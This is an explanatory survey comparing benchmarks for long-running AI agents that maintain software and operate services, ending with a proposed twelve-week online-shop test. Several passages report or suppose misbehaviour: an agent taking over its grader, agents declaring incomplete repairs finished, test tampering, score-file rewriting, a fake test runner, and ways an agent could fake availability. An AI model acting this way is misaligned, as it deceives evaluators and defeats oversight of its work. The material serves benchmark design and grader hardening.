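Both agents correctly chose a rollback, but the service took up to five minutes to recover after Keep-agent's rollback, while Claude Code's had only two minutes to take effect. Outside the benchmark, Claude Code's rollback would probably have restored the service a few minutes later, and a slow repair is much better than none. SRE-Marathon counts Keep-agent's repair as a success and Claude Code's as a failure because its faults follow a fixed schedule.

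### Did the users notice?

The degradation figure measures harm to users more directly. At each moment, the scorer multiplies the number of requests arriving by the share that are failing or slow, and adds this up over the run. It then divides the result by the same total for a run with the same application and schedule but no agent.

Suppose the online shop gets 10 requests a second and a fault makes half of them fail for ten minutes. With no agent, 3,000 requests fail. An agent that restores the service after four minutes reduces this to 1,200, or 40% of the no-agent total. An agent that rolls back the wrong service, and so makes every request fail for five of the ten minutes, increases it to 4,500, or 150%.

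With Kimi K2.5, four of the methods (RAG, COCA, Codex and OpsMem) left users worse off than no agent, at 124% to 151%. With Luna, the same four did better than no agent, at 77% to 94%. ReAct did worse with Luna (101%) than with Kimi (87%). Some of the harm may come from careless interventions. About a third of ReAct's actions with Luna touched services outside the incident it said it was fixing.

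Chance probably explains much of these differences too. OpsMem repaired nothing with Luna and still had the best figure, 77.4%. ORBIT never took an action, so its runs were effectively extra runs without an agent, and their figures were 92.8% and 98.6%. With Kimi, OpsMem took only five actions in three runs but finished at 124.3%. The researchers compared each run with a single recording of the system without an agent. Repeating that recording several times would show how much the figure varies by chance.

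### Far busier than a real on-call shift

*Being On-Call*, a chapter in Google's guide to SRE, estimates that an incident takes six hours of work on average, including the analysis and bug fixes afterwards, so Google aims for at most two incidents per 12-hour shift. At that rate, SRE-Marathon's 60 faults would fill 30 shifts. Google also gives an engineer about five minutes to respond to an alert on a critical service, and some of SRE-Marathon's faults end sooner than that.

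The comparison isn't exact, because the agents don't have to write up incidents and software should react faster than a person who has just woken up. But the time limits are tight for agents too. In SREGym, without noise, the average time to a repair was about 6 minutes for Codex, 12 for Claude Code and 13 for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, counting runs that timed out as 30 minutes. Those agents had only one fault to handle and ran 19 to 28 reading commands before first attempting a repair. In SRE-Marathon, ReAct stops after ten steps per turn, and a four-minute fault leaves it two turns.

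The researchers also ran ReAct on lighter schedules, which inject one fault per turn and leave every fault in place until the end.

| Schedule | Faults correlated | Faults located | Faults repaired | All three stages | Marathon-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 faults | 80.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 16.7% | 38.9 |
| 10 faults | 72.8% | 28.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% | 34.8 |
| About 60 faults | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 0% | 25.4 |

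ReAct repaired half of the faults when it faced five and had enough time. The near-zero repair rate in the full runs is therefore partly due to the schedule, either because there are too many faults or because they vanish too soon. The experiment can't show which, because the short runs also differed from the full runs in hardware, seed and the time between turns.

The table also shows how much the score depends on diagnosis. With five faults, ReAct repaired 50% and located 20%, so at least 30% were repaired without a matching diagnosis, and those repairs earned no credit. Some of the rejected diagnoses may have been right, because the scorer accepts only names from a fixed list and gives zero to a correct cause described in other words. For SREGym, Clark and colleagues used a language model as the judge instead, because this kind of matching had marked correct answers as wrong in earlier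 benchmarks. SRE-Marathon uses exact matching so that every score rests on recorded evidence, which makes the located column a lower bound on correct diagnoses.

The agent may also be unable to fix some faults with the tools it has. Clark and colleagues object to fault injectors that produce only a symptom, such as dropped network packets, because an operator can end the problem only by stopping the injector. SRE-Marathon uses injectors of this kind for some of its network faults and hides them from the agent. If restarting or reconfiguring a service doesn't clear these faults, even a perfect agent would score below 100.

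Each run had to cost less than $8, or about 13 cents per fault, and the most expensive method spent $4.45. The researchers chose cheap models because real operations teams process large numbers of alerts every day. That is reasonable, but it means the top score of 41.3 doesn't measure what the best models can do.

SRE-Marathon reverts every fault, so an agent that ignores all 60 ends with a healthy system. In the Microsoft study, only 7.9% of incidents were transient. In SWE-Milestone and SWE-Maintain, an error that the agent leaves behind makes later work harder, but in SRE-Marathon this can happen only during the few minutes when faults overlap. A longer test would need to leave at least some faults in place until the agent repaired them.

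### Incident-Arena: knowing when the repair is done

Incident-Arena, published in October 2026, tests newer models than SRE-Marathon does, but it goes back to giving agents one task at a time. Its 20 tasks use open-source business software, including a chat service and a program for managing a company's accounts and inventory. Each task injects one or more faults while simulated users keep working. The agent has an hour and must declare when it has finished. The benchmark was run 3,000 times across ten models at various effort settings.

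GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its runs, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 44%. A typical GPT-6 Astra run cost $2.78, about 20 times SRE-Marathon's maximum budget per fault. Among the eight models with five effort settings, the pass rate rose only from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost per run more than doubled.

To pass, an agent must bring the service back within its normal limits while traffic continues, change only what the task permits, and make a repair that survives a restart. SRE-Marathon stops checking a repair when the benchmark reverts the fault, at most about 12 minutes after the fault began, so it would not detect a fix that disappears the next time the service restarts.

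Agents usually found the right actions quickly, with a median of 3.3 minutes to the first one. In 1,638 of the 2,967 runs with usable records, the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, but only 966 of those runs passed. In 340 of the 672 failures, the agent declared success while the service was still unhealthy, sometimes because a queue of delayed work was still draining, but more often because the agent had not cleaned up damage from the fault, such as duplicate records. In another 329, the agent had broken a safety rule, for example by raising a database connection limit too far after already correcting the limit.

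Agents that declared within two minutes of completing the fix passed 71.7% of the time, while those that took ten minutes or more passed 18.6%. Many of the slower agents probably kept changing things. Agents that left the system alone after the full fix passed 69.6% of the time, compared with 53.0% for those that made further changes. It helps to watch the service under load, without changing it, until the measurements settle.

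Agents also often failed to notice that a fix was incomplete. In 595 runs on tasks with several faults, the agent applied only part of the fix, and in 549 of those it declared the task complete. A person on call would often discover a remaining fault when the next alert arrived, but in Incident-Arena the run ends when the agent declares the task complete.

A side experiment shows how a single check can mislead an agent. The researchers changed one task so that a hidden program restored the fault about once a second, which made any repair impossible. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the problem. In each of these runs it had checked only once, and its test had succeeded in the moment before the fault returned, so its report matched what it had seen. On the unmodified task, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs.

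Incident-Arena's researchers also found a more serious shortcut in an early version, where Claude Opus 5 took control of the program that graded it instead of completing the task. They blame the flawed environment, which lacked instructions on how to submit the work. Any test that gives an agent administrative access to a running system for weeks will have to protect its grader and event schedule from the agent.

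## SCLATE: making weeks pass in a test

SRE-Marathon's faults arrive roughly in real time, so an hour of outages takes at least an hour to run. A two-month test run this way would take two months, and the model's developer might well have replaced the model by then. A server crash in week seven would mean starting again. The agent would also be idle for most of that time, because once it finished its work it would have nothing to do until the next request, alert or nightly job.

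Simulators usually skip idle time by moving the clock straight from one scheduled event to the next, a method called discrete-event simulation. This works when everything is simulated, but an agent runs real programs, which take real time. Suppose the agent that maintains the online shop starts an eight-minute test run at 10:20, and the next scheduled event is a backup at 02:00. A clock that only jumps would go to 02:00 at once, and the test run would appear to have lasted 15 hours and 40 minutes. A ten-minute limit would therefore stop the run, and the backup would copy a half-edited project.

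*SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. The platform, built at Apple, runs existing agents through tests that span days or weeks on a "hybrid clock".

### Flow while busy, jump when idle

A test registers its events with SCLATE's scheduler, including requests to the agent, changes to its surroundings, and the start and end of each working session. The agent's side can register events too, such as a nightly job that tidies its notes. The scheduler then repeats a short loop:

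```
repeat:
    record the time, the state of the system and what the agent has done
    ask every source of events for its next event
    if the agent or a background job is busy:
        move the clock forward by the real time that has passed
        if any events are now due, carry out the earliest
    otherwise, if no events are left:
        stop
    otherwise:
        move the clock to the earliest event and carry it out
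```

The clock runs at normal speed while the agent thinks, while a test suite runs, or while a background job holds it to that speed. Events due during that time still happen and can interrupt the agent. In one large set of runs, 36% of the notifications for Claude Code arrived while it was working.

Here is an invented day at the shop:

| Simulated time | What happens | Clock | Real time used so far |
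|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 to 10:40 | A request arrives to let customers pick a delivery day, and the agent writes and tests the code | flows | 40 minutes |
| Monday 10:40 to Tuesday 02:00 | Nothing | jumps | 40 minutes |
| Tuesday 02:00 to 02:12 | The nightly job adds up Monday's orders | flows | 52 minutes |
| Tuesday 02:12 to 03:00 | Nothing | jumps | 52 minutes |
| Tuesday 03:00 to 03:25 | The database becomes unreachable, an alert wakes the agent, and the agent restores the connection | flows | 77 minutes |
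| Tuesday 03:25 to 10:00 | Nothing | jumps | 77 minutes |

Now suppose the agent makes a careless change on Monday that slows the nightly job from 12 minutes to 75. The job is still running when Tuesday's outage begins at 03:00, so it loses the database partway through, and the agent has to repair a half-finished set of totals as well as the connection. If the clock only jumped, the outage would begin a moment after the job did, whether the job needed 12 minutes or 75.

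Skipping hours is a problem for a shop, though, because nobody orders anything between 10:40 and 02:00, so a memory leak doesn't grow and a disk doesn't fill up. If simulated customers counted as activity, the clock would never jump. A test could add the missing orders in bulk before the next event, since SCLATE's events can change stored data, but someone would have to work out what a slow fault would have done in the meantime. The shop's own server also keeps running through the jump, and any part of it that measures elapsed time may register 15 hours in a second. This would correctly expire an overnight login, but it could also make a health check wrongly report that the database has not responded since morning.

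### Giving ordinary software the simulated date

An agent can learn the date from its instructions, the `date` command, the timestamps on files or the entries in a log. If a test changes only the instructions, these sources will give different dates. SCLATE therefore uses libfaketime, an open-source library that loads alongside an unmodified program and gives it a simulated time when it checks the clock. In the runs Jung and colleagues show, the simulated date appeared in the agents' opening instructions, in their shell commands and in the records of their memory systems. Jobs that Claude Code and another harness, Hermes, had scheduled for themselves also ran at the right simulated times.

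The method works only for programs that get the time through the shared system libraries. Most programs written in Go, for example, bypass them and would get the real date. Kubernetes is written in Go, so a test that combined SCLATE with SRE-Marathon's applications would need another way to control the time there. A false date also doesn't change what a package server offers, so a test with real libraries must separately hide versions released after the simulated date.

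SCLATE runs the agent under a separate user account that cannot read the scheduler's files, the correct answers or the grading code. This would help against the kind of shortcut that Claude Opus 5 found in Incident-Arena, but an agent that maintains servers often needs administrator rights, which would let it read those files anyway. A test that grants those rights would have to keep the scheduler and grader on a different machine.

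### Forty days in six hours

Jung and colleagues adapted seven existing benchmarks to SCLATE. Only one of them, MetaClaw, spans weeks of work. It gives an agent 346 small jobs over 30 workdays, spread over 40 calendar days. The agent creates or corrects files in a developer's workspace, or answers multiple-choice questions about them. It should follow five standing rules, for example on how to write timestamps and name files.

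The 100 MetaClaw runs covered three harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and Hermes), several kinds of memory and ten models. The median run took 5.9 hours, 162 times faster than real time. In one run, 70 jumps skipped 39.5 simulated days in a total of 22 seconds.

A recorded day from that run resembles the invented one. On Monday, March 23, the session opened at 10:00. The agent saved the main facts from the previous workday and then did ten jobs. When it finished, the clock jumped 15.6 hours to 02:00, when the memory system GBrain condensed eight saved facts into three. That took one second of flowing time, and the clock then jumped to Tuesday morning.

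The speed-up shrinks as the agent does more work. At 5.9 hours for 346 jobs, each job took about a minute, or 12 minutes per workday. If the agent worked for two hours every workday, the same 40 days would take 60 hours, and the speed-up would fall to 16. Long software projects would still finish in days rather than weeks, but the jumps save only waiting time and don't reduce the cost of the agent's work.

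To check the clock, the researchers ran 50 scenarios from Gaia2, a benchmark with events timed to the second, on both its original platform and SCLATE. Every event arrived in the right order, within two seconds of its scheduled time. Pass rates on the two platforms overlapped, and results differed between platforms about as often as between runs on the same platform.

### What agents carried from one session to the next

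SCLATE stops the agent at the end of each session, so whatever it knows the next day has to come from files or a memory system. Claude Code and Hermes each have a built-in memory, which stores notes, and the researchers could switch it off or add an outside system on top. This table averages MetaClaw accuracy over the ten models:

| Memory | Claude Code | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 50.2% |
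| Built-in | 60.6% | 64.6% |
| Built-in plus Mem0 | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| Built-in plus Hindsight | 66.0% | 64.2% |
| Built-in plus GBrain | 66.8% | not run |

Some form of memory helped every model under both harnesses. Adding an outside memory system had mixed results, lowering accuracy in 11 of 50 comparisons with built-in memory, eight of them under Hermes. Each combination ran only once, and with 346 jobs, chance typically moves a score by two or three points, so many of the differences between outside systems mean little.

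Memory could also matter more than the choice of model. Under Claude Code, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 40.2% without memory and 69.7% with Mem0. Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model, scored 48.6% and 66.8%.

Gemini 3.7F depended least on memory. It often searched the transcripts of its earlier sessions, which the harness keeps even when memory is off, and scored 63.9% and 73.4% without memory in the two harnesses. Rereading old transcripts can substitute for good notes, but it uses many more tokens. Gemini 3.7F used a median of 528 million per run, compared with 95 to 242 million for the other models.

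Notes can also run out of room. SCLATE spread the long conversations of LongMemEval, a recall test, over consecutive simulated days and asked a question about them in the last session. Using the model GLM-5.3F and their built-in memory, Claude Code answered 85 out of 100 questions correctly and Hermes answered 66. Hermes's memory has a small size limit and rejects new facts once it is full. Adding Hindsight, which has no such limit, raised Hermes's score to 77. A maintainer's notes would keep growing for months, so this failure would probably appear in a longer test even if it didn't in the first few weeks.

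Training can change what an agent writes down. After training on the first 20 days of MetaClaw, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, was more accurate on the last ten days in all six combinations of harness and memory, though its accuracy never exceeded 22%. Its records more often described what the agent had done, and less often what the user had asked for. In the one combination examined closely, facts that named the agent rose from 15.7% to 47.0% of the total. Records of what the agent did, such as "I moved the country prices into their own file", are usually more useful to a maintainer.

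These results may overstate the value of memory for maintaining software. MetaClaw's rules recur throughout the 30 days, and an agent that breaks one receives corrective feedback it can write down. In FeatureArc, nobody told the agent about its errors. In ProEvolve, records from earlier versions lowered most scores after a tool disappeared. The coding tasks that Jung and colleagues ran on SCLATE, including those from SWE-bench Verified, each fit in one session, so they don't show whether memory helps an agent maintain the same code for weeks.

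### Events that depend on what the agent does

Gaia2 runs on ARE, a platform from Meta that keeps time with a queue of events. *ARE* (2025) describes several ways to trigger an event, which the shop can illustrate:

- An absolute trigger is a date and time. The payment company closes its old interface at 09:00 on March 1.
- A relative trigger is a delay after something else. A customer complains two hours after the agent releases a new checkout page.
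- A conditional event waits until the system is in a certain state. The warehouse asks for instructions once an order has no delivery date.

Relative triggers let consequences follow from the agent's own actions, but they also mean that two agents no longer face the same events at the same times. If a test also includes events fixed in advance, like SRE-Marathon's faults, it can compare agents fairly only on those fixed events.

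ARE's clock runs in real time until the agent calls a tool that waits for a set period or for the next notification. The clock then jumps from event to event. An agent that never calls such a tool gets no speed-up, whereas SCLATE's clock jumps whenever nothing is busy. Only the scenario can add events to ARE's queue, so ARE can't put the agent's own scheduled jobs on the timeline.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) uses ARE to test agents on a simulated phone with apps such as email, chat and shopping. The benchmark has 1,120 scenarios, and software checks each change the agent makes against the changes a human author listed. In one group, called Time, timing is part of the task. For example, the agent must ask some colleagues who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes.

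GPT-5 had the best overall score, and the worst possible score on Time. The more it thought, the better it did on ordinary tasks and the worse on timed ones:

| GPT-5 setting | Execution (carrying out a series of changes) | Time | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal thinking | 31.9% | 5.2% | 18.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% | 34.6% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% | 42.1% |

The researchers then repeated the Time scenarios without counting the time the models took to respond. The pass rate rose from 0.0% to 34.4% for GPT-5 at its high setting, and from 8.1% to 26.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 could therefore do about a third of these tasks, but was too slow to pass any of them when response time counted. Newer models do better even when it counts. In SCLATE's runs of Gaia2, Claude Sonnet 5 passed 28.1% of the Time scenarios in Claude Code, 29.4% in Hermes, and 13.8% in Codex.

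The timing of grading also matters. When Jung and colleagues ran Hermes on Gaia2's original platform, it scored each Time scenario at the agent's first message to the user, so an agent that sent a progress report and then finished the job on time still failed. They had to change this rule before comparing the two clocks. A maintenance test could have the same problem if it graded the response to an outage at the agent's first status update.

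Time scenarios last at most five minutes, which keeps them easy to write and run. They test whether an agent can act at the right minute, but they don't require it to remember a date for weeks.

### Calendars that the agent advances

The simplest way to make a year pass in a test is to let the agent advance simulated time with a command. CEO-Bench and YC-Bench both do this, with the agent running a fictional startup. The agent makes decisions about prices, staff and customers, but has no product code to maintain.

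| | CEO-Bench | YC-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated time | 500 days | one year |
| Each command moves the clock to | the next week | the next event, such as payday |
| Starting money | $1 million | $200,000 |
| Models tested | 16, three runs each | 12, three runs each |
| Best result | Claude Fable 5, $12.6 million in its best run | Claude Opus 4.6, $1.27 million on average |
| Models that made a profit | 3, counting best runs | 5, on average |
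| What the agent keeps | a memory file, with its history cleared every week | the last 20 turns and a notepad |

CEO-Bench rewards spending now for a return months later. Its best agents wrote programs to forecast customer losses and cash, and Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made more accurate four-week forecasts than three weaker models. Even so, a fixed set of rules with no language model ended with $15.8 million, more than any agent. The comparison favours the rules a little, because they were chosen as the best of 24 versions on the same random seed used in the agents' runs. Outages in CEO-Bench happen at random, with a daily probability that falls when the company spends more on operations. An outage lowers the product's quality but doesn't give the agent a broken program to repair.

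*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope with forgetting. About a third of the clients are traps whose jobs turn out to be at least three times larger than advertised. The agent can recognise them only from repeated failures, and it loses that history after 20 turns unless it writes a note. Notepad use predicted success better than any other behaviour the researchers measured.

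Models did not always follow their own notes. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down that it should take one job at a time, then accepted four on the next turn. It went bankrupt in two of its three runs. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run and kept a list of bad clients, but it still accepted a job from one of them months later. Keeping more history did not always help either. Of four models tested with longer histories, three did best with 30 turns, and all four got worse beyond their own best length.

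### What each clock can test

| Clock | Urgency | Waiting | Forgetting | Preparing for a known date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLATE | yes | yes | yes | possible, but not yet tried with a deadline weeks away |
| ARE and Gaia2 | yes | yes, up to five minutes in the Time scenarios | little, because scenarios are short | only minutes ahead in the Time scenarios |
| CEO-Bench | no | yes, in steps of a week | yes | yes |
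| YC-Bench | no | yes, from event to event | yes | yes |

In the two business tests, no time passes while an agent thinks, so it could spend an hour on an urgent problem and lose nothing. SCLATE and Gaia2 count that hour, along with any delays on the servers running the model, so the same model may score differently on a busy day. Counting every delay is reasonable for an outage at 03:00, because customers have to wait whatever the cause, but it makes almost no difference for a deadline in March.

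Testing whether an agent can wait for the right moment is harder than it looks. After a risky release, a sensible maintainer might check the shop again in an hour. In CEO-Bench the agent can't check again until a week later, but in SCLATE it can schedule a check with its harness, and the test's clock will stop at that time.

Agents forget in these tests because SCLATE ends the agent's session, CEO-Bench clears its history and YC-Bench keeps only 20 turns. Moving the simulated date forward doesn't cause forgetting by itself. If the harness kept the whole conversation, an agent could jump three months and still have every word of it. Test designers have to choose one of these rules deliberately, because the rule determines how much the agent's notes matter.

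A test of whether an agent prepares for a deadline needs a warning, enough time to act and a penalty for acting too late. The shop's payment interface has all three, and SCLATE could skip most of the five months' notice. Suppose the replacement doesn't support refunds yet and the agent decides to check again on January 10. If the agent couldn't schedule events, the clock would jump past that date to the next customer request or outage while the agent was idle. SCLATE lets the agent schedule its own reminders, so an agent that planned ahead could migrate in January, while one that set no reminder might next hear about the interface when payments failed.

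## How the tests compare, and a twelve-week test assembled from their parts

SCLATE's clock could be used to test an agent on a long maintenance job, but as of early December 2026 no published test appears to have one agent build a system and then maintain it through both library changes and outages. *DevOps-Gym* (2026) tests agents on the main tasks in developing and operating software, but it doesn't follow one system through weeks of change. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes something while an agent is in the middle of a coding task, but only once per run.

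| Test | Who wrote the starting code | Does the agent's code carry forward? | Do libraries change? | Does a service run? | Clock | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | developers | no | no | no | none | share of tasks where every hidden test passes |
| SWE-CI | developers | yes, up to 20 rounds | no | no | none | weighted average of progress toward a fixed set of tests |
| SWE-Milestone | developers | yes | not as a task | no | none | new behaviour added, balanced against old behaviour broken |
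| SWE-Chain | developers | yes, release by release | no | no | none | the same two counts, with a different rule for old failures |
| Multi-step SWE | the agent in 34 chains, developers in 35 | yes, 5 to 15 steps | in the migration chains | only during grading | real time limits | share of chains where every step passes |
| SWE-Maintain | developers | in one of two paired runs | no upgrade-only tasks | no | none | gap between the paired runs |
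| DepBench | developers | no | yes, one bump per task | no | real time limit | share of upgrades that pass |
| SRE-Marathon | developers of three demonstration applications | repairs last for one run | no | yes, with traffic | real time, in two-minute turns | credit for grouping alerts, diagnosis and repair |
| SWE-Shift | developers | within one task | in some scenarios | no steady traffic | the agent's own actions | success with and without a change |
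| SCLATE | depends on the test | yes | not in the published runs | not in the published runs | simulated calendar | depends on the test |

Multi-step SWE comes closest on building, DepBench on library changes and SRE-Marathon on outages, but their parts can't be combined without changes. DepBench can check every version bump because its hidden tests come from a developer's earlier repair of the same project. A system that the agent designed itself has no such repair, and nobody can predict its function names.

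Multi-step SWE suggests a way round this. Zeng and colleagues grade each program only through external interfaces, such as the command line or network, which the instructions describe. A combined test could do the same, and could also name a few libraries that the agent must use. For each version bump, the grader would run the agent's code from before the bump with the new library version. If the hidden tests still passed, that agent would have nothing to repair.

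### Twelve weeks at the online shop

The following test is an illustration that nobody has run. The agent starts with an empty folder and builds an online shop with a catalogue, a basket and a checkout. The 84 simulated days begin when the shop opens to customers. A request for a new feature arrives every Monday. The schedule also includes six version bumps, one deprecation and four outages.

| Week | Monday's request | Other events |
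|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charge shipping by country | |
| 2 | Print return labels | Day 10: a patch release that affects nothing the shop uses |
| 3 | Accept discount codes | Day 15: the payment company announces that its old interface will close on day 57 |
| 4 | Let customers pick a delivery day | Day 24: the label library renames a function |
| 5 | Sell gift cards | Day 33: the database becomes unreachable at 03:00 |
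| 6 | Produce a monthly sales report | Day 38: the money library rounds half-cents differently |
| 7 | Add customer accounts | Day 45: the database driver stops closing connections by itself. Day 47: the shop runs out of connections |
| 8 | Allow partial refunds | |
| 9 | Show prices in a second currency | Day 57: the old payment interface closes. Day 59: a security fix for the login library. Day 62: the shipping company's service stops answering |
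| 10 | Print customs forms | |
| 11 | Warn staff about low stock | Day 73: a new major version of the web framework, which needs a newer label library. Day 76: a wrong setting sends the shop to the wrong database port |
| 12 | Merge duplicate accounts | |

The agent has seven days to complete each bump. The refund request is scheduled for week 8 because an agent that hasn't yet moved to the new payment interface will write refunds for the old one and then have to rewrite them a week later.

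A random seed sets the hour when three of the outages begin. Whether the outage on day 47 happens depends on the agent. According to the driver's release notes, programs must now close their own connections, and an agent that reads the notes can add the missing line on day 45. If the shop still leaves connections open 48 hours after the upgrade goes live, it runs out of connections and customers see errors.

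Jung and colleagues describe SCLATE's scheduler as accepting events that depend on the system's state or the agent's actions, so SCLATE can trigger this outage. SCLATE would have to open the leaked connections itself, because its clock skips the quiet hours in which they would have accumulated.

Each event also needs checking before it goes into the schedule, and SWE-Shift has good rules for this. An agent that ignores the change must fail, at least one valid recovery must exist, and a second solution that works differently must also pass. The last rule guards against failing agents that solve a problem in a way the test's designers didn't expect, which matters more here than in a test with a developer's repair to compare against.

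### Scoring the run, with 121 minutes to spare

The grader copies the shop's code every Sunday and tests the copy. An invented agent might end with these results:

| Measure | Result | As a share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests met by the end of their week | 10 of 12 | 0.83 |
| Of those, still working on day 84 | 9 of 10 | 0.90 |
| Bumps completed within seven days | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| Payment migration | ready by day 49, eight days before the closure | 1 |
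| Availability | 122 minutes of downtime | 99.899% |

The Sunday copies also show that the agent finished the payment migration between day 42 and day 49. With the old interface switched off, the copy from day 42 fails and the copy from day 49 passes.

The second row is included because a change can pass every test of the new feature and still break something else. In a SWE-Shift scenario based on Django, a framework for building websites, a collaborator added an interface while the agent was working. The agent used the interface and later removed it, and all 39 of the task's original tests still passed. Only a separate check for the collaborator's work detected the removal.

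Availability is the share of time in which the shop works. Eighty-four days contain 120,960 minutes, so a target of 99.9% allows about 121 minutes of downtime. The agent's four outages lasted 21, 58, 34 and 9 minutes, a total of 122 minutes, which is just over the limit. The second took longest because the agent restarted the shop, which cleared the connections only for a while, and had to return when they ran out again.

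That budget is generous if the agent fixes each outage properly. In SREGym, agents with one fault to handle and no distractions took 6 to 13 minutes on average, so four outages would use at most about half of the budget. Incomplete repairs are a bigger danger than running out of time, and they are easy to miss when the clock jumps.

Suppose the database comes back at 03:21 on day 33, a Friday, but orders still fail silently and no alert fires. The agent ends its session, and the simulated clock jumps to Monday's request at 10:00. Customers have then been unable to buy anything for another 78 hours and 39 minutes, 39 times the whole budget. The scorer should place a trial order before and after every jump, and count the skipped time as downtime if both fail. It would also be fair to send the agent a customer's complaint after an hour or so, since a real shop would get one.

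### Control runs

Suppose an agent ends the twelve weeks with only 58% of its requests working. The library changes could be to blame, or the outages, or the agent may just be poor at writing shops. Three control runs with the same requests on the same days can separate these causes. One leaves out the churn, meaning the bumps and the deprecation. Another leaves out the outages, and a third leaves out both. The invented figures below are averages over several runs of each kind:

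| Requests working on day 84 | No outages | With outages |
|---|---|---|
| No churn | 90% | 86% |
| With churn | 74% | 58% |

The agent scores 90% with no churn or outages, so it loses 10 points on ordinary feature work. Adding only churn lowers the score by 16 points, and adding only outages lowers it by 4. If the two didn't affect each other, the agent would score 90 − 16 − 4 = 70% on the full run. It scores 58%, so it loses another 12 points when they are combined. A plausible reason is that an agent under pressure ends an outage by rolling the shop back to last week's release, which also undoes an upgrade and a feature. Neither DepBench nor SRE-Marathon could detect this, because neither combines churn with outages.

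The outage on day 47 complicates this comparison because it can't happen without the bump. The run without churn therefore has three outages and the full run has four, so some of the 12 points may come from the extra outage. The best fix is to exhaust the connections some other way in the run without churn, at the same hour and with the same symptoms. The run without outages needs a version of the driver that closes its own connections.

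The control runs also differ in code, because by day 45 the agent will have written somewhat different code for the shop in each run, even where the events were the same. SWE-Shift avoids this by saving the agent's history and workspace partway through a task and continuing twice from that copy, once with a change and once without.

All 17 systems that Huang and colleagues tested did worse with the change. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.4% of the unchanged continuations and 24.8% of the changed ones. When it succeeded without the change, it also succeeded with the change only 30% of the time. When a tool or login session changed during the task, or the agent's earlier evidence went out of date, no system ever succeeded in both continuations.

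Those figures probably overstate the harm, because a changed continuation has to meet extra conditions, such as looking up the current state again after the last edit. In one scikit-learn task, the agent's code passed the original tests, but the agent failed because it skipped that lookup and edited more than it was allowed to. The models' output also varies randomly, so two continuations from the same copy would sometimes get different results even if neither contained a change. A second unchanged continuation would show how often this happens. SWE-Maintain's first event is a control of this sort.

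For the shop, the same method would mean saving everything on day 44 and continuing twice from that copy, once with the driver upgrade and once without. SCLATE can save and restore both the agent's files and its memory, so this looks feasible. The result would apply only to the shop as it stood that day, so the test would need saved copies from several runs.

Two further controls would be easy to add. The first would give one agent a reference shop, written by the test's designers, on day 43 and compare its last six weeks with those of an agent that keeps its own shop. This would help show whether an agent's own code makes upgrades harder, which *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* leaves open because it excluded commits that only updated dependencies. The second would run the shop with no agent, as Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) did in *SRE-Marathon*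 to get a baseline for harm to users.

### Answers in reach, and versions from the future

Agents look for existing fixes wherever they can. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* reports on a Northwestern University study of 112 real security bugs. With web search on, one agent fetched the project's actual fix within its first four tool calls. Another found an earlier related fix in the project's full git history and copied it almost line for line. A third read a configuration file that pointed to the correct patch.

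The shop is safer in one respect, because its features are new and no public project contains the finished code. But if the dependency upgrades use real libraries, many other projects have already made them. Maintainers normally read how other projects handled an upgrade, so it would be odd to forbid it.

 

Luo and colleagues sensibly block only the task's own project. Multi-step SWE is stricter, and in 56 of its 69 chains the agent can reach only the model. The shop's agent also needs its own git history to roll back a bad release, so the designers have to keep the hidden tests and the event schedule out of that repository.

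Package versions from after the simulated date would do more damage. Suppose the simulated calendar starts in January 2026 and the test actually runs in December. On day 10 the agent installs the latest version of each library and gets the one published in November. Most of the remaining version bumps are then unnecessary, because the shop already has newer versions than the scheduled ones.

*TimeMachine-bench* (2026), a test of moving old projects to newer libraries, addresses this by giving the installer a package index that hides every release after a chosen date. It needs only two fixed dates per project, an old one when the code works and a later one when it breaks, and its 1,145 tasks were built automatically. The shop would need a cutoff that moves forward with the simulated clock, and a filter on other routes to the same files, such as code-hosting sites and copies already stored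 in the container.

An index can't hide what the model learned in training. A model trained on text from the summer of 2026 may know in simulated January that the label library will rename its function in week 4. It might prepare for the change, which inflates its score, or call the new name too early and crash. To limit this, designers could write some of the libraries themselves and publish them only on the test's private index, with release notes. The database driver is a good candidate, because avoiding its trap depends on reading those notes. Invented libraries are smaller and tidier than real ones, though, so a mixture of the two seems best.

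### Guarding the grader for twelve weeks

In DepBench, 71 of the 1,262 failed runs were labelled "test tampering", meaning the agent had weakened or bypassed tests. The label covers only failed runs, and the agents gained little from tampering because the hidden tests replaced theirs before grading.

Zeng and colleagues tried several attacks on their own graders. In one, a background process rewrote the score file to show a pass. In another, planted code posed as the test runner and reported every test as passing. A third switched off deprecation warnings in a settings file, so old code looked modern. Their graders now rebuild the program from its source in a separate container, stop the agent's processes before computing the score, and collect warnings from inside the running program.

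The shop can use most of this on its Sunday copies. Availability is harder to protect, because the grader has to measure it on the live shop, where the agent controls every program. If the trial orders always came from the same customer, an agent could process only those. It could also accept every order and then discard it. The trial orders should look like ordinary ones and come from another machine, and the grader should check that each order can be looked up, paid for and refunded afterwards.

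Graders can also fail a correct fix. Help Net Security describes an agent that wrote a correct fix and its own test, but the test clashed with the maintainers' test file and the benchmark recorded a failure. Such mistakes add up in a long test. If 3% of requests had a faulty hidden test, a schedule of 12 requests would contain at least one about 31% of the time. The designers should play through the whole schedule with their reference shop before they test any agent, which would also show whether 121 minutes is achievable.

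### Luck, cost and the missing engineer

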